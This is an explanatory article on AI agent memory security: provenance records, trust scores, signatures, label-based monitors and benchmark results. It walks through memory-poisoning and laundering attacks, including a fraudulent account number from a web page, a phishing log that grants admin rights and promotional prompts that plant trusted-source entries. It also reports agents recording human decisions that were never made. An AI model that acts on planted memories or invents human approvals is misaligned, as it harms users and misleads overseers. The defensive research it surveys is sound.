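# Provenance, Trust Scores and Version Control for AI Agent Memory, and the Risk of Agents Storing Their Own Outputs

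## How an agent's memory works and how false entries get into it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. The agent takes in information, reasons about it in text, acts by calling a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, then takes in the result and repeats the process. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls this the perception-reasoning-action cycle. Many agents also keep a memory store, a collection of text or structured records that the agent writes to in one session and reads from in later ones. Each record, called an entry, may hold a user's preference, a fact from a web page, or a lesson the agent drew from its own work.

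Agents need such a store because the model does not normally learn from its conversations. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same between sessions, and it can only read a limited amount of text at once. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of memory systems, adds that people cannot directly look up, correct or delete a single fact inside the parameters, but can do all three with plain text in a store. A store also lets the agent fetch a few relevant entries instead of rereading months of history. However, a false entry can steer the agent's later behaviour as easily as a true one.

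### Writing, retrieving and acting

Imagine a purchasing agent that orders goods and pays suppliers for a small firm. After a few weeks its store holds five entries.

| Entry | Content | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | Pay the supplier Alder within 30 days | The user told the agent |
| m2 | Alder's bank account has changed, with a new account number | The agent read it on a web page |
| m3 | A note restating m2 | The agent wrote it after reading the page |
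| m4 | Pay Alder within 30 days, to the new account | The agent combined m1 and m3 in its weekly summary |
| m5 | A delivery address, unrelated to Alder | The user told the agent later |

Suppose a fraudster wrote the web page. Three of the five entries then contain the same lie, and one of them, m4, also contains the correct payment terms.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Chen and colleagues write much the same cycle as a chain of functions. Extraction $E$ picks statements worth keeping out of a dialogue $D$. Updating $U$ fits them into the store $M$. Retrieval $R$ fetches the entries relevant to a query $q$, and the agent $A$ produces an answer $y$ from them:

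$$M = U(E(D)), \qquad R_q = R(M, q), \qquad y = A(R_q, q)$$

The answer depends on the original conversation only through $M$. If extraction garbles something, the later steps use the garbled version, and the final answer alone doesn't show which step went wrong.

In extraction, a model reads the conversation and writes short statements, usually with metadata such as a date. Summarising condenses many statements into a few. Both lose detail, and they can easily drop a phrase like "according to a web page". That phrase is missing from m4, which is a small case of laundering, a transformation that makes content from an untrusted source appear to come from a trusted one.

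A memory system must decide what to do with each new statement. In one that Salesforce describes, a pipeline chooses whether to add, update, delete or disregard each candidate memory. To update an entry, the system must recognise that two statements describe the same fact, and many stores do this by checking whether the texts are similar enough. Some then overwrite the old entry, while others keep it and mark it as out of date so that a mistaken merge can be reversed. The mark only helps if retrieval uses it. Murshed (2026) found in *StaleBench* that the memory system Graphiti marks superseded statements as invalid when writing, but its default retrieval ignores the mark.

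Retrieval mostly works by similarity too. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system does the same to the query and scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The few highest-scoring entries go into the text that the model reads. The score doesn't depend on whether $m$ is true, who wrote it or when. If the purchasing agent looks up where to send Alder's money, m2, m3 and m4 will probably all score well, since they all mention Alder and an account. An entry with Alder's real account number would score about the same.

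Murshed measured how much this matters using real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Murshed added the old and new versions to a store in order, then asked for the current value. On 468 test facts, similarity ranking put an outdated version first 53% of the time, even with no adversary. Reordering the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of queries, up from 46%. However, the outdated version usually stayed in the retrieved text alongside the current one, and one of the two language models answering the questions did worse with the reordered results than with the original order.

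Overwriting similar entries removes most old versions, and it put the current value first on 86% of queries. That figure fell to 51% when later statements shortened names ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), because the store then often failed to match statements about the same fact.

Both repairs also depend on the newer statement being the better one. That's reasonable for a cyclist's team but wrong for m2, because the fraudster's account number is newer than the real one. A store that ranks recent versions higher would put the fraudster's number above the real one, and a store that overwrites old versions would delete the real number.

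### Planted, mistaken and out of date

Contamination means that a memory store contains false or harmful entries. It has three main causes: an adversary plants an entry, the agent makes a mistake when writing one, or an entry that was once true becomes outdated.

Planting is memory poisoning, in which an adversary gets content into the store to steer the agent later. It resembles prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. David Kasabji, a security specialist interviewed in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), distinguishes the two by persistence, since the effect of prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, while a planted memory can come back weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers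 planted preferences as well as planted instructions.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses a narrower definition, limited to entries that the agent later treats as authoritative when deciding what to authorise, and gives a help-desk example. An agent looking into a login problem for a user named Bob finds a log entry, sent from a phishing address, stating that Bob is a verified administrator. It grants Bob administrator rights and stores the note "Bob has admin". In a later session, the agent gives Bob's requests extra trust because of the note. The note is accurate by then, so a check on whether it is true would miss the fault, which is that the agent granted the rights on the basis of a log entry from a phishing address.

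Cisco researchers found a route like this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post on the site of the software-security nonprofit OWASP, a developer only had to copy a code project and approve the installation of the packages it needed. The malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every session. Anthropic closed this route in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt.

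Ordinary companies have also tried to plant entries. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over a 60-day period and found 50 distinct prompts written to put promotional entries into the memories of AI assistants. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, in industries including finance, health and legal services. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools such as the software package CiteMET supply ready-made code for these buttons.

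These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the entries or went on to give skewed advice. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The case is therefore good evidence that people want to do this and that trying it takes little effort, but weak evidence about how much harm it did. The route also makes defence harder because the instruction arrives in the box where the user types, so a memory store that only distinguishes "user" from "web page" would probably record the user as its source.

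False entries can get into memory without an attacker. Chen and colleagues built long simulated conversations containing about 15,000 facts that a memory system should record, and checked each step of the memory cycle separately. They found that existing systems produce and accumulate false entries during extraction and updating, and that these errors carry through into answers. In one of their examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has replaced an earlier dislike, and the system stores "dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly calls a user's friend Mark, the user corrects the name to Joseph, and the system still stores Mark. The second error seems more worrying because the false entry came from the assistant's own words, even though the user had corrected them. It is an example of self-ingestion, in which an agent's own outputs go into the memory that it later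 treats as evidence.

The third cause, staleness, can be hard to spot because the new information may never mention the old. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this implicit conflict. If the purchasing agent's user mentions that the firm has moved to another city, m5 is probably out of date, although nobody has told the agent that the address is wrong. They wrote 400 such scenarios, validated by experts, to test whether models notice that an earlier belief no longer holds, reject questions that assume it, and act on the new state unprompted. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in the user's question and struggled to recognize when one change in a user's life should invalidate related memories.

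These causes call for different defences. A scanner that looks for malicious instructions would not flag "dislikes parrots", because it contains none, and knowing that m5 came from the user does not show that it is still right. The causes can also combine, as when the agent accurately copied the planted lie in m2 into m3.

### The OWASP guidelines

OWASP (2025) lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06) as the sixth entry in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which had input from more than 100 experts and practitioners. An early public draft of the entry, *ASI06*, listed unintended causes as well as attacks, including invented details in summaries and agents that "confirm" one another's summaries. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as the real-world example for the entry.

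ASI06 contains nine guidelines, which the developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes and compares with a home-made health-tracking assistant. Several are standard security practice: encrypt the data, restrict access, keep different users' memories apart, and scan new entries before saving them. The rest are more specific to memory:

- Source attribution. Every entry should carry a record of its source, and the system should watch for suspicious updates or unusual numbers of them.
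- Trust scores. Operators of shared stores should attach scores to entries and let low-trust entries lose weight over time. A high-impact entry should need two separate factors before retrieval surfaces it, for example a provenance score and a tag showing that a human verified it.
- Expiry. Unverified entries should lapse, which limits how long a planted one can do damage.
- Snapshots and rollback. Operators should be able to return to an earlier state and to quarantine suspect entries, meaning to keep them for inspection but out of retrieval. OWASP has since released open-source software, Agent Memory Guard, which according to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) screens every read and write.
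- No automatic re-ingestion. An agent's own outputs should not flow back into trusted memory by default, because errors could then reinforce themselves. OWASP calls this "bootstrap poisoning".

The guidelines are only a sentence or two each, and they leave the builder to work out the hard parts, such as how to compute a trust score, what counts as verified, and which of an agent's outputs are safe to keep. Expiry is an example of the difficulty. If m2 expires after 30 days, m3 and m4 remain, because the agent wrote them later and each entry's expiry is timed from when it was written.

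The re-ingestion rule is also unclear. Velida counts the health assistant as compliant partly because it saves only its own written replies and discards the raw data its tools returned. But those replies are the agent's outputs, and the discarded data was the evidence for them. The assistant does fetch fresh data when a conversation resumes, which helps, but Velida concedes that reopening an old conversation puts the assistant's earlier replies, including any mistakes, back into the model's context.

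Applied to the purchasing agent, the controls come down to a set of questions about m1 to m5:

- Provenance, the record of where an entry came from and how the agent produced it: can anyone looking at m4 tell that half of it comes from the user and half from a web page?
- Laundering: once the agent has restated m2 in its own words, does m3 still count as untrusted web content?
- Trust scores: how far should the agent rely on m2, and do m2, m3 and m4 count as three sources for the new account number or as one?
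- Authority, meaning what an entry is allowed to cause: if m4 is good enough to answer a question about payment terms, is it also good enough to send money?
- Self-ingestion: if the agent reads m4 next week and writes another summary from it, does the new account number start to look better established, although nobody has checked it?
- An admission gate, a check that decides whether a proposed entry enters trusted memory: should the agent have stored m3 and m4 at all, and would a phone call to Alder have settled it?
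- Rollback to a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory state: if the firm goes back to the day before m2 arrived, how does it avoid losing m5, which is genuine and came later?
- Selective repair, which removes a bad entry and its unsupported consequences while keeping everything else: can the firm delete m2 and m3, cut the account number out of m4, and leave m1 and m5 alone?

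## Provenance: recording where each entry came from

Someone who reads only m4, the instruction to pay Alder within 30 days to the new account, can't tell that the 30 days came from the user and the account number from a web page. A provenance record would show both origins. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general provenance standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data.

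A single field called "source" tends to mix up four things. For m2, the entry with the new account number, they are:

- Source, meaning who or what supplied the claim. This is the fraudster who wrote the web page, although the agent knows only a web address.
- Channel, the route by which the claim arrived. Here it is the agent's web-reading tool.
- Lineage, the links from an entry to the earlier entries and observations that it derives from. m2 links to the page, and m3 links to m2.
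- Evidence, meaning whatever would confirm the claim, such as a phone call to Alder on a number that the firm already had. m2 has none.

An entry's source can easily differ from the channel it came through, as with the "Summarize with AI" links, where a company's advertising arrived through the user's own input box. Many designs nevertheless reduce source and channel to a single origin class: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or untrusted outside content.

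A false entry can also have a complete and accurate provenance record. m2 would still be a lie if the store held the page's address, the time of reading and a full copy of the text. *Remembering Through Change* (2026), which describes a memory design that links summaries to archived observations, proves that following the links returns exactly the sources on record, provided that every link points to something still in the archive. The proof holds whether or not the summaries are true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, similarly distinguishes influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Provenance does help people decide what to check. Anyone who knows that the account number came from a web page has a good reason to phone Alder before paying.

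### Older theory: PROV and databases

PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a web page or a memory entry. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is responsible for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In these terms, the weekly summary was an activity that used m1 and m3 and generated m4, and the purchasing agent was responsible for that activity.

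Derivation is a stricter relation than use. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. The standard doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation took place. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because a log can show which entries were in the model's context but not which ones affected what it wrote. If the model reads the delivery address (m5) while rewriting the payment instruction (m4) for next week's summary, the log will list m5 as an input to m4, whether or not it affected the rewrite.

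Wang and colleagues therefore grade links by how they came to exist. The agent's software can log some directly, such as which entries a step read. A person or another model has to infer others afterwards. The weakest kind, in their view, is a link the agent declares itself, for example by citing a source. To establish that m4 depended on m3, someone would have to rerun the summary without m3 and see whether the account number disappears, because more detailed logging would not show the dependence.

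Database researchers studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a known query computes each result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes "why" provenance, the source data that influenced the existence of a result, from "where" provenance, the location from which the query extracted it. The "why" provenance of m4 is m1 and m3 together, while its "where" provenance traces the payment terms to m1 and the account number to m3.

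A list of contributing inputs still leaves something out, as Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed. In their example, a query produces two results that have the same contributing rows, $r$ and $s$. However, the query can compute the first result from $r$ alone and the second from $s$ alone, so distrust of $r$ should affect them differently. They record this by attaching a polynomial to each result, in which multiplication means "used together" and addition means "or, alternatively":

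$$\text{first: } 2r^2 + rs, \qquad \text{second: } 2s^2 + rs$$

The first polynomial means that there are two ways to get its result by using $r$ twice and one way by using $r$ and $s$. Setting $r = 0$, which amounts to discarding that row, reduces the first polynomial to $0$ and the second to $2s^2$, so only the second result remains.

The same notation helps with memory. Let $u$ be the user's message about payment terms and $w$ the web page. The instruction in m4 needs both, so its provenance is $u \cdot w$. If the firm had also confirmed the account number in a phone call to Alder, $c$, an entry giving only that number would have provenance $w + c$. Rejecting the web page would then invalidate m4 but not the account number entry. A flat list of parents wouldn't show this difference, since both entries have two roots.

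### What an entry should record

Recent proposals for agent memory overlap a good deal in the fields they ask for. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, give one of the most complete lists, and Wang and colleagues add the transformation applied and the update history. A combined list, filled in for m4, might look like this:

| Field | Question it answers | Value for m4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Who or what wrote this entry? | The purchasing agent |
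| Channel | By what route did the content arrive? | The weekly summary job |
| Session | During which run, and what else could the model see? | An identifier for that run |
| Time | When, and so what could the writer not yet have known? | Date and time of writing |
| Parent entries | What does it derive from? | m1 and m3 |
| Transformation | Did the writer copy, summarise, merge or infer? | Merged |
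| Model version | Which model did the rewriting, and which other entries are suspect if it turns out to be faulty? | Name and version |
| Raw record | Where is the original text? | None of its own, only through m1 and m3 |
| Content hash | Has anyone altered the entry since? | A short fingerprint of the text |

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory for coding agents, also requires a reason for writing the entry. The entry's provenance field must point to at least one raw item, such as a command's output or human feedback. The system marks entries without such a link for review, and can keep them out of retrieval. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes linking each entry to the user's original request and to the permission under which the agent wrote it.

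None of m4's own fields mentions a web page, so the reader has to follow its parent links. m4 links to m1 and m3. m1 links to a message from the user, while m3 links to m2, which links to the web page. m4 therefore has two roots, the user's message and the page, and the account number traces back only to the page. m5 links only to a later message from the user.

### Hard cases

**Merged entries.** *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) notes that a merged entry in a plain store looks like a fresh note. The study's labelled store keeps all the sources of the entry's parts, their lowest trust level and their earliest expiry date. Under that rule, m4 would expire when m3 does, which plain expiry failed to achieve, but the correct payment terms in m4 would expire too. *LMLineage* (2026) records the origins of each sentence, using pointers into the original documents instead of copying the text. This is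 finer-grained, but m4 is a single sentence, so its record would list both origins without showing which one supplied the account number.

Parent lists are also often incomplete. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 unedited memory entries twice, first against only the passages the memory writer had cited, then with up to 12 more passages retrieved from the earlier conversation. The wider search found support for nearly 60% of the entries that had looked unsupported. An entry that its citations don't support is therefore more likely to have an incomplete parent list than to be wrong, at least in these conversations. But 17–21% of all entries stayed unsupported after the wider search.

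Some unsupported entries come from combining true statements. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The history may show that the user moved and had a new job, but not that the job was the reason for the move. The fault in m4 is similar. The user said to pay within 30 days, and the page gave an account number, but nobody with authority told the agent to pay into that account. Automated checking doesn't reliably catch such errors. The language models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported entries.

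**Overwritten entries.** Suppose the agent replaced Alder's real account number in the store with the fraudster's on Tuesday, and someone restored the real one on Thursday. Copies of the store from Monday and Friday would be identical, even if the agent had paid the fraudster on Wednesday. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) makes the general point that such copies show only the net change between them. Explaining Wednesday's payment requires the store to log each change as it happens and keep the old version. PROV treats a revision as a kind of derivation, so the new version would have the old one as a parent.

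**Inferences from training.** Suppose the agent notices that the new account number starts with "DE" and stores the note "Alder banks in Germany". The number came from m2, but the model learned in training that "DE" means Germany, and no entry or document in the store contains that fact. *LMLineage* lists the model itself as a possible source, with its name and a confidence weight. That seems better than attributing the whole inference to m2, but the firm still can't inspect the training data to see where the model learned the rule, or whether it learned it correctly. The firm can check the note against a second source and use the model-version field to find other notes from the same model.

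**Agents can make up sources.** Philip Ward, who runs a team of coding agents that share a store of documents, describes a case in *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (2026). While reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, Ward saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had put the line in a shared document, and the working agent couldn't tell where it had come from. Ward says this has happened a few times.

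Ward doesn't suspect malice. Agents tend to describe shared work with phrases like "we decided" and "you approved", and these can end up recorded as fact. He thinks this is worse than an ordinary mistake because later agents might challenge a doubtful claim, but they defer to a human decision. This is one person's account and doesn't measure how often the error happens, and Ward found it only because he happened to be watching. Still, it shows a weakness in any store where the model fills in the provenance of its own entries. W3C's standard allows for this problem by treating a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own provenance, so a reader can ask who recorded them and when.

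The obvious fix is to have the surrounding software fill in the fields. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, the model only proposes what to remember, and the software stores and labels it. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) keeps information from users, agents and outside sources distinguishable, and does not let content raise its own trust level. Such a store would record an agent as the writer of the entry about Phil, and the entry would have no link to a message from Ward unless the agent supplied one. The lack of a link would be a good reason to doubt the entry. But if the agent can choose its own links, it might cite a real message in which Ward said something else, and someone would have to open the message to find out.

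### What current memory systems leave out

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and rated seven memory systems, including MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM. All seven have at least partial mechanisms for writing and retrieving memories. None has a full mechanism for handling conflicts between entries, detecting outdated entries, or checking entries against their evidence, and only Mem0 and Reflexion are rated as partly supporting evidence checks. The systems are mostly designed for recall, personalisation and efficiency, and do little to track where an entry came from or what it later influenced.

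The systems that do better on evidence come from security research. They use information-flow control, which tracks how information moves through an agent while it runs. According to the survey, they recover how the current run uses a memory, but this record doesn't outlast the session. They are therefore poorly suited to m2, which may cause a payment weeks after the agent read the page.

The survey team assigned these ratings without an independent second rater and covered only a selection of systems. Some newer designs record more. *Eywa* (2026), for example, never rewrites its raw evidence. The system can revise the beliefs drawn from that evidence, but it can only add to the links between evidence and beliefs. Evaluation has a similar gap, since neither of the two memory benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests whether an entry can be traced to its source.

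### Keeping the raw evidence

A link to a source is useful only if the source is still stored. Summaries lose details before anyone knows which will matter. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a severe peanut allergy that becomes "dietary preferences". If the store has discarded the original conversation, nobody can recover the allergy from the summary.

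The TierMem system stores memory in two layers. The lower layer holds the full conversation history in pages of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which the system never changes. The upper layer holds short summaries, each linked to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, TierMem first retrieves summaries, and a small model called a router checks whether they contain enough to answer it. If they don't, the system reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the history for up to three rounds.

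Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations:

| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, then raw pages if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

So the two-layer system got most of the benefit of the raw history in well under half the time. The paper reports a 54% reduction in input tokens, but this leaves out the tokens the router reads. Counting those, the reduction is about 46%. The system did less well on a second benchmark, LongMemEval, where it answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for summaries and 80.8% for raw pages.

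Most of the gain comes from keeping the raw text at all, and the provenance links add a smaller improvement by showing the system where to look first. When Zhu and colleagues removed the links and let the system search the whole history instead, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 85.1% to 83.6% overall, and from 81.7% to 77.5% on the questions that went to the raw pages. The router is a weak point, since it sent only about 72% of the questions that needed raw pages to them.

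TierMem can also save what it finds in the raw pages as new summaries, each linked to the pages that support it. Over three passes through the same questions, the number of correct answers from summaries alone rose from 819 to 1,083, while overall accuracy stayed about the same (85.1%, then 84.5%). Repeating the same questions probably makes this result look better than it would otherwise, but it suggests that an agent can store some of its own findings without losing track of their sources.

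Besides adding to answering time, a raw log takes up storage, which the figures above don't cover, and keeps private details that a summary would have dropped. It also only helps catch errors the agent made when recording what a source said. If the agent had miscopied the account number into m3, checking the saved web page would reveal the mistake. But the check will pass if the agent copied the fraudster's number correctly, because the saved page will match m3.

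### Hashes and signatures

The provenance record needs protection, because someone who can edit m2 might also edit the field that identifies it as web content. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different string. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of an entry's hash can later recompute the hash and compare the two to see whether the entry has changed. The copy has to be kept where an attacker can't change it, since otherwise the attacker could replace both the entry and its hash.

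A digital signature solves part of this. The writer uses a private key to compute the signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Ouyang and Hou's design, each user, tool and agent that writes to the store has its own key, and the signature covers every other field, including the parents and the time. A signed entry also contains a hash of the original source data and another of the text that the model had in view when it wrote. If someone saved the web page, the source hash lets the firm confirm that the saved copy is the page the agent read, even if the fraudster has since changed the site, but the hash can't be used to recover an unsaved page.

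Ouyang and Hou use a Merkle log to detect deleted entries, which signatures on single entries can't reveal. The log hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes those, and continues until one value remains. Changing or removing any old entry changes this final value, so an auditor who kept an earlier copy of it can detect the change. The whole scheme adds less than a millisecond to each memory operation, which is negligible next to a call to a language model, so the delay doesn't explain why signing is rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signed or tamper-evident records in the published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed.

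The guarantees hold only if attackers don't get the private keys or take over the computer that runs the agent. Even then, a valid signature shows only that the holder of a key signed this exact entry. It is not evidence that the content is right or that the parent list is complete. Ouyang and Hou tested signatures and a Merkle log alone against three types of scripted attack, and these defences stopped only one. One of the two that got through was the kind of laundering that produced m3. The agent wrote m3 and nobody has altered it since, so its signature would be valid.

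## How an untrusted origin gets hidden, and rules that preserve it

To anyone who sees only m3 and its signature, the fraudster's account number looks like the agent's own knowledge. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three routes by which this kind of laundering happens:

- The agent paraphrases untrusted content into a note of its own, as it did when it turned m2 into m3.
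- A trusted tool repeats the content. If the agent passes the new account number to the firm's accounting software to format a supplier record, the number comes back from a tool that the firm trusts, although the tool checked nothing.
- Several planted items imitate agreement. The fraudster could put the number on three websites, and a store that treats repetition as confirmation would become more confident in it.

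An attacker can use these routes without breaking into the memory store. In the first two, the agent itself obscures the content's untrusted origin during its normal work.

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority that the defence gives an entry, which means that for some entry $x$ and some laundering step $\tau$,

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

where $D$ is the level of authority assigned. A defence that distrusts m2 as web content but accepts m3 as the agent's own note is malleable.

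Inspecting the text more closely doesn't solve the problem, because m3 looks like any other business note. Louck had language models score memory entries for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and tried six cut-offs for blocking. The strictest cut-off blocked every laundering attack but also every legitimate action. Of the cut-offs that allowed every legitimate action, the best still let 26% of the attacks succeed.

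### Labels that follow information

Information-flow control bases the decision on where data came from instead of how it reads. It attaches a label to data at its source and passes the label on to everything derived from it. Labels can express secrecy, meaning who may see the data, or integrity, meaning how far to trust it. Louck uses three integrity levels, which from lowest to highest are untrusted, agent and trusted. An entry made from several inputs gets the lowest of their labels:

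$$\text{label}(m_4) = \min(\text{label}(m_1), \text{label}(m_3))$$

m1 came from the user and is trusted, but m3 descends from the web page, so m4 is untrusted too. This follows an integrity rule that K. J. Biba set out for computer systems in 1977, under which low-integrity input may not raise an item's trust.

The same rule can cover text that a language model writes. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across queries, a model without tool access reads the untrusted text, and its output inherits the labels of what it read, so rewording the text doesn't remove them. The design also tracks influence that involves no copying. If the agent works through a list of suppliers from a web page, everything it produces along the way gets the page's label, because the page determined which steps ran.

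If labels could only fall, the agent could never act on some true and useful information. For example, suppliers sometimes change banks and announce it on their websites. A workable system needs a way to raise labels, and attackers will try to misuse it.

### Louck's construction

Louck's design places a piece of software called a monitor between the agent and its memory and tools. The design has four parts:

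1. The monitor fixes an entry's authority when the agent writes it, going by the channel on which the content arrived and never by the text. Content from the user or a trusted tool may trigger actions. The agent's own notes may inform answers. Untrusted outside content has no authority, although the agent can still show it to the user along with its source.
2. A derived entry inherits the least trusted label among its inputs. The same applies to tools, so the accounting software's neatly formatted record is as untrusted as the number that went into it.
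3. An untrusted value can drive a consequential action, such as a payment, in only two cases. Either two independent trusted parties vouch for the value, or the user freshly authorises that particular action. Two parties are independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data source. The user's authorisation works once and covers an exact tool, value and amount, so nobody can swap in another account number after the user approves.
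4. The monitor records writes, elevations and decisions in a log where each record includes a hash of the one before, so that later tampering breaks the chain.

Suppose Alder's invoice falls due. The agent retrieves m2, m3 and m4 and proposes a payment to the new account. The monitor first identifies the value that matters for security, the account number in the payment call. It then looks for untrusted entries that support it and finds all three, since m3 inherited its label from m2 and m4 inherited it from m3. If it had found none, it would have allowed the payment at this point.

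Next, the monitor counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the number. The count is zero, because the firm's supplier register still lists the old account and the bank hasn't confirmed the number. The agreement between m2, m3 and m4 doesn't raise the count. The user hasn't authorised this payment either, so the monitor refuses it. The agent then has to ask the user for a one-time confirmation.

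If Alder really had moved banks, and both the register and the bank confirmed the new number, the agent would make the payment without asking the user. But the rule only ensures that someone with authority decides, so a user who approves the request without checking will still pay the fraudster.

### What the theorems prove

The security condition is that no entry of untrusted origin causes a consequential action without two independent trusted parties or a fresh user authorisation behind it. Louck built a small formal model of writing, retrieving and acting, and used a program called a model checker to go through every state it can reach. In this model:

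- Any defence that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that depends on content, can break the condition. The checker found a three-step example: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, act on it.
- Without fixing origin at write time, a defence can also break the condition.
- A defence that fixes origin at write time and raises authority only in the two permitted ways satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

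The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. To extend the third theorem, Louck uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every possible step. The checker confirmed this for the small model, even when starting from states the model can never reach. Louck then argues by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions, so the result should hold at any size. Paraphrasing, for example, changes only an entry's text and links, and the monitor's decision depends on neither.

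The model differs most from a real store at that step. In the model, paraphrasing edits an existing entry, whose origin stays in place. The purchasing agent instead wrote m3 as a new entry, so software had to detect that its inputs included untrusted content. The third theorem therefore proves that permanent labels are sufficient, but does not establish whether a given memory system will keep them attached.

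### The benchmark

Louck tested five kinds of defence with eight language models from six vendors, using scenarios in areas such as payroll, healthcare and procurement. Louck counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate, corroborated actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
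| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Louck's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The monitor's 0% comes from 192 runs for each laundering route and another 192 for direct attacks.

The comparison is less informative than it looks, because Louck did not run the rival systems but wrote a fixed rule to represent each class of them. Once the rules are fixed, the experiment mostly measures how often a language model attempts the attacker's action. The trust-score rule accepts any entry that looks benign, so it lets through as many laundering attacks as having no defence. The lineage figure of 47% equals the average of the undefended rates for paraphrasing (74%) and tool repetition (68%) and 0% for fake agreement. The monitor scores 0% because its rule refuses these actions whenever the labels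 are right, as they were in this test.

Louck's more realistic tests are better evidence. One used Mem0, a memory system that rewrites entries as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in half of the undefended episodes and in none of the 96 with the monitor. With or without the monitor, 95 of 96 legitimate actions were allowed. The labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrites. Louck also reproduced four attacks published by other researchers, which succeeded 38% of the time against an undefended agent and never in 1,152 attempts against the monitor.

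When Louck removed the route for raising authority in a separate test, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Nobody has measured how often a real firm has two independent trusted sources for a routine payment. When a firm lacks them, the user has to confirm each action that relies on an untrusted value.

### MemLineage in its own terms

Louck's lineage rule stands in for MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system. Its signatures and Merkle log can't stop laundering, so MemLineage also keeps a graph that links each entry to its parents. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the entry. Labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and an entry $c$ takes the riskiest label among the parents $p$ whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

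$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \,:\, w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link on a path from an untrusted source exceeds the threshold, the entry at the end stays untrusted, however long the path is.

Whether an entry inherits the untrusted label then depends on the weights. The simplest setting gives a weight of 1 to whatever was in the model's context at the time of writing. Another uses a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, which avoids labelling entries untrusted because of something irrelevant in the context. But the estimates can shrink along a chain of entries. If the first link gets 0.9 and each later one gets 70% of the weight before it, the fifth gets $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at that step, because MemLineage treats an entry as trusted if it has no parent with a high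 enough weight.

Louck's criticism of this default is fair when the weights are estimated. It is less fair for the simplest setting, which Ouyang and Hou used for their main results. There the software itself records what the agent had retrieved, so paraphrasing m2 wouldn't remove m3's link to it, although it does in Louck's version.

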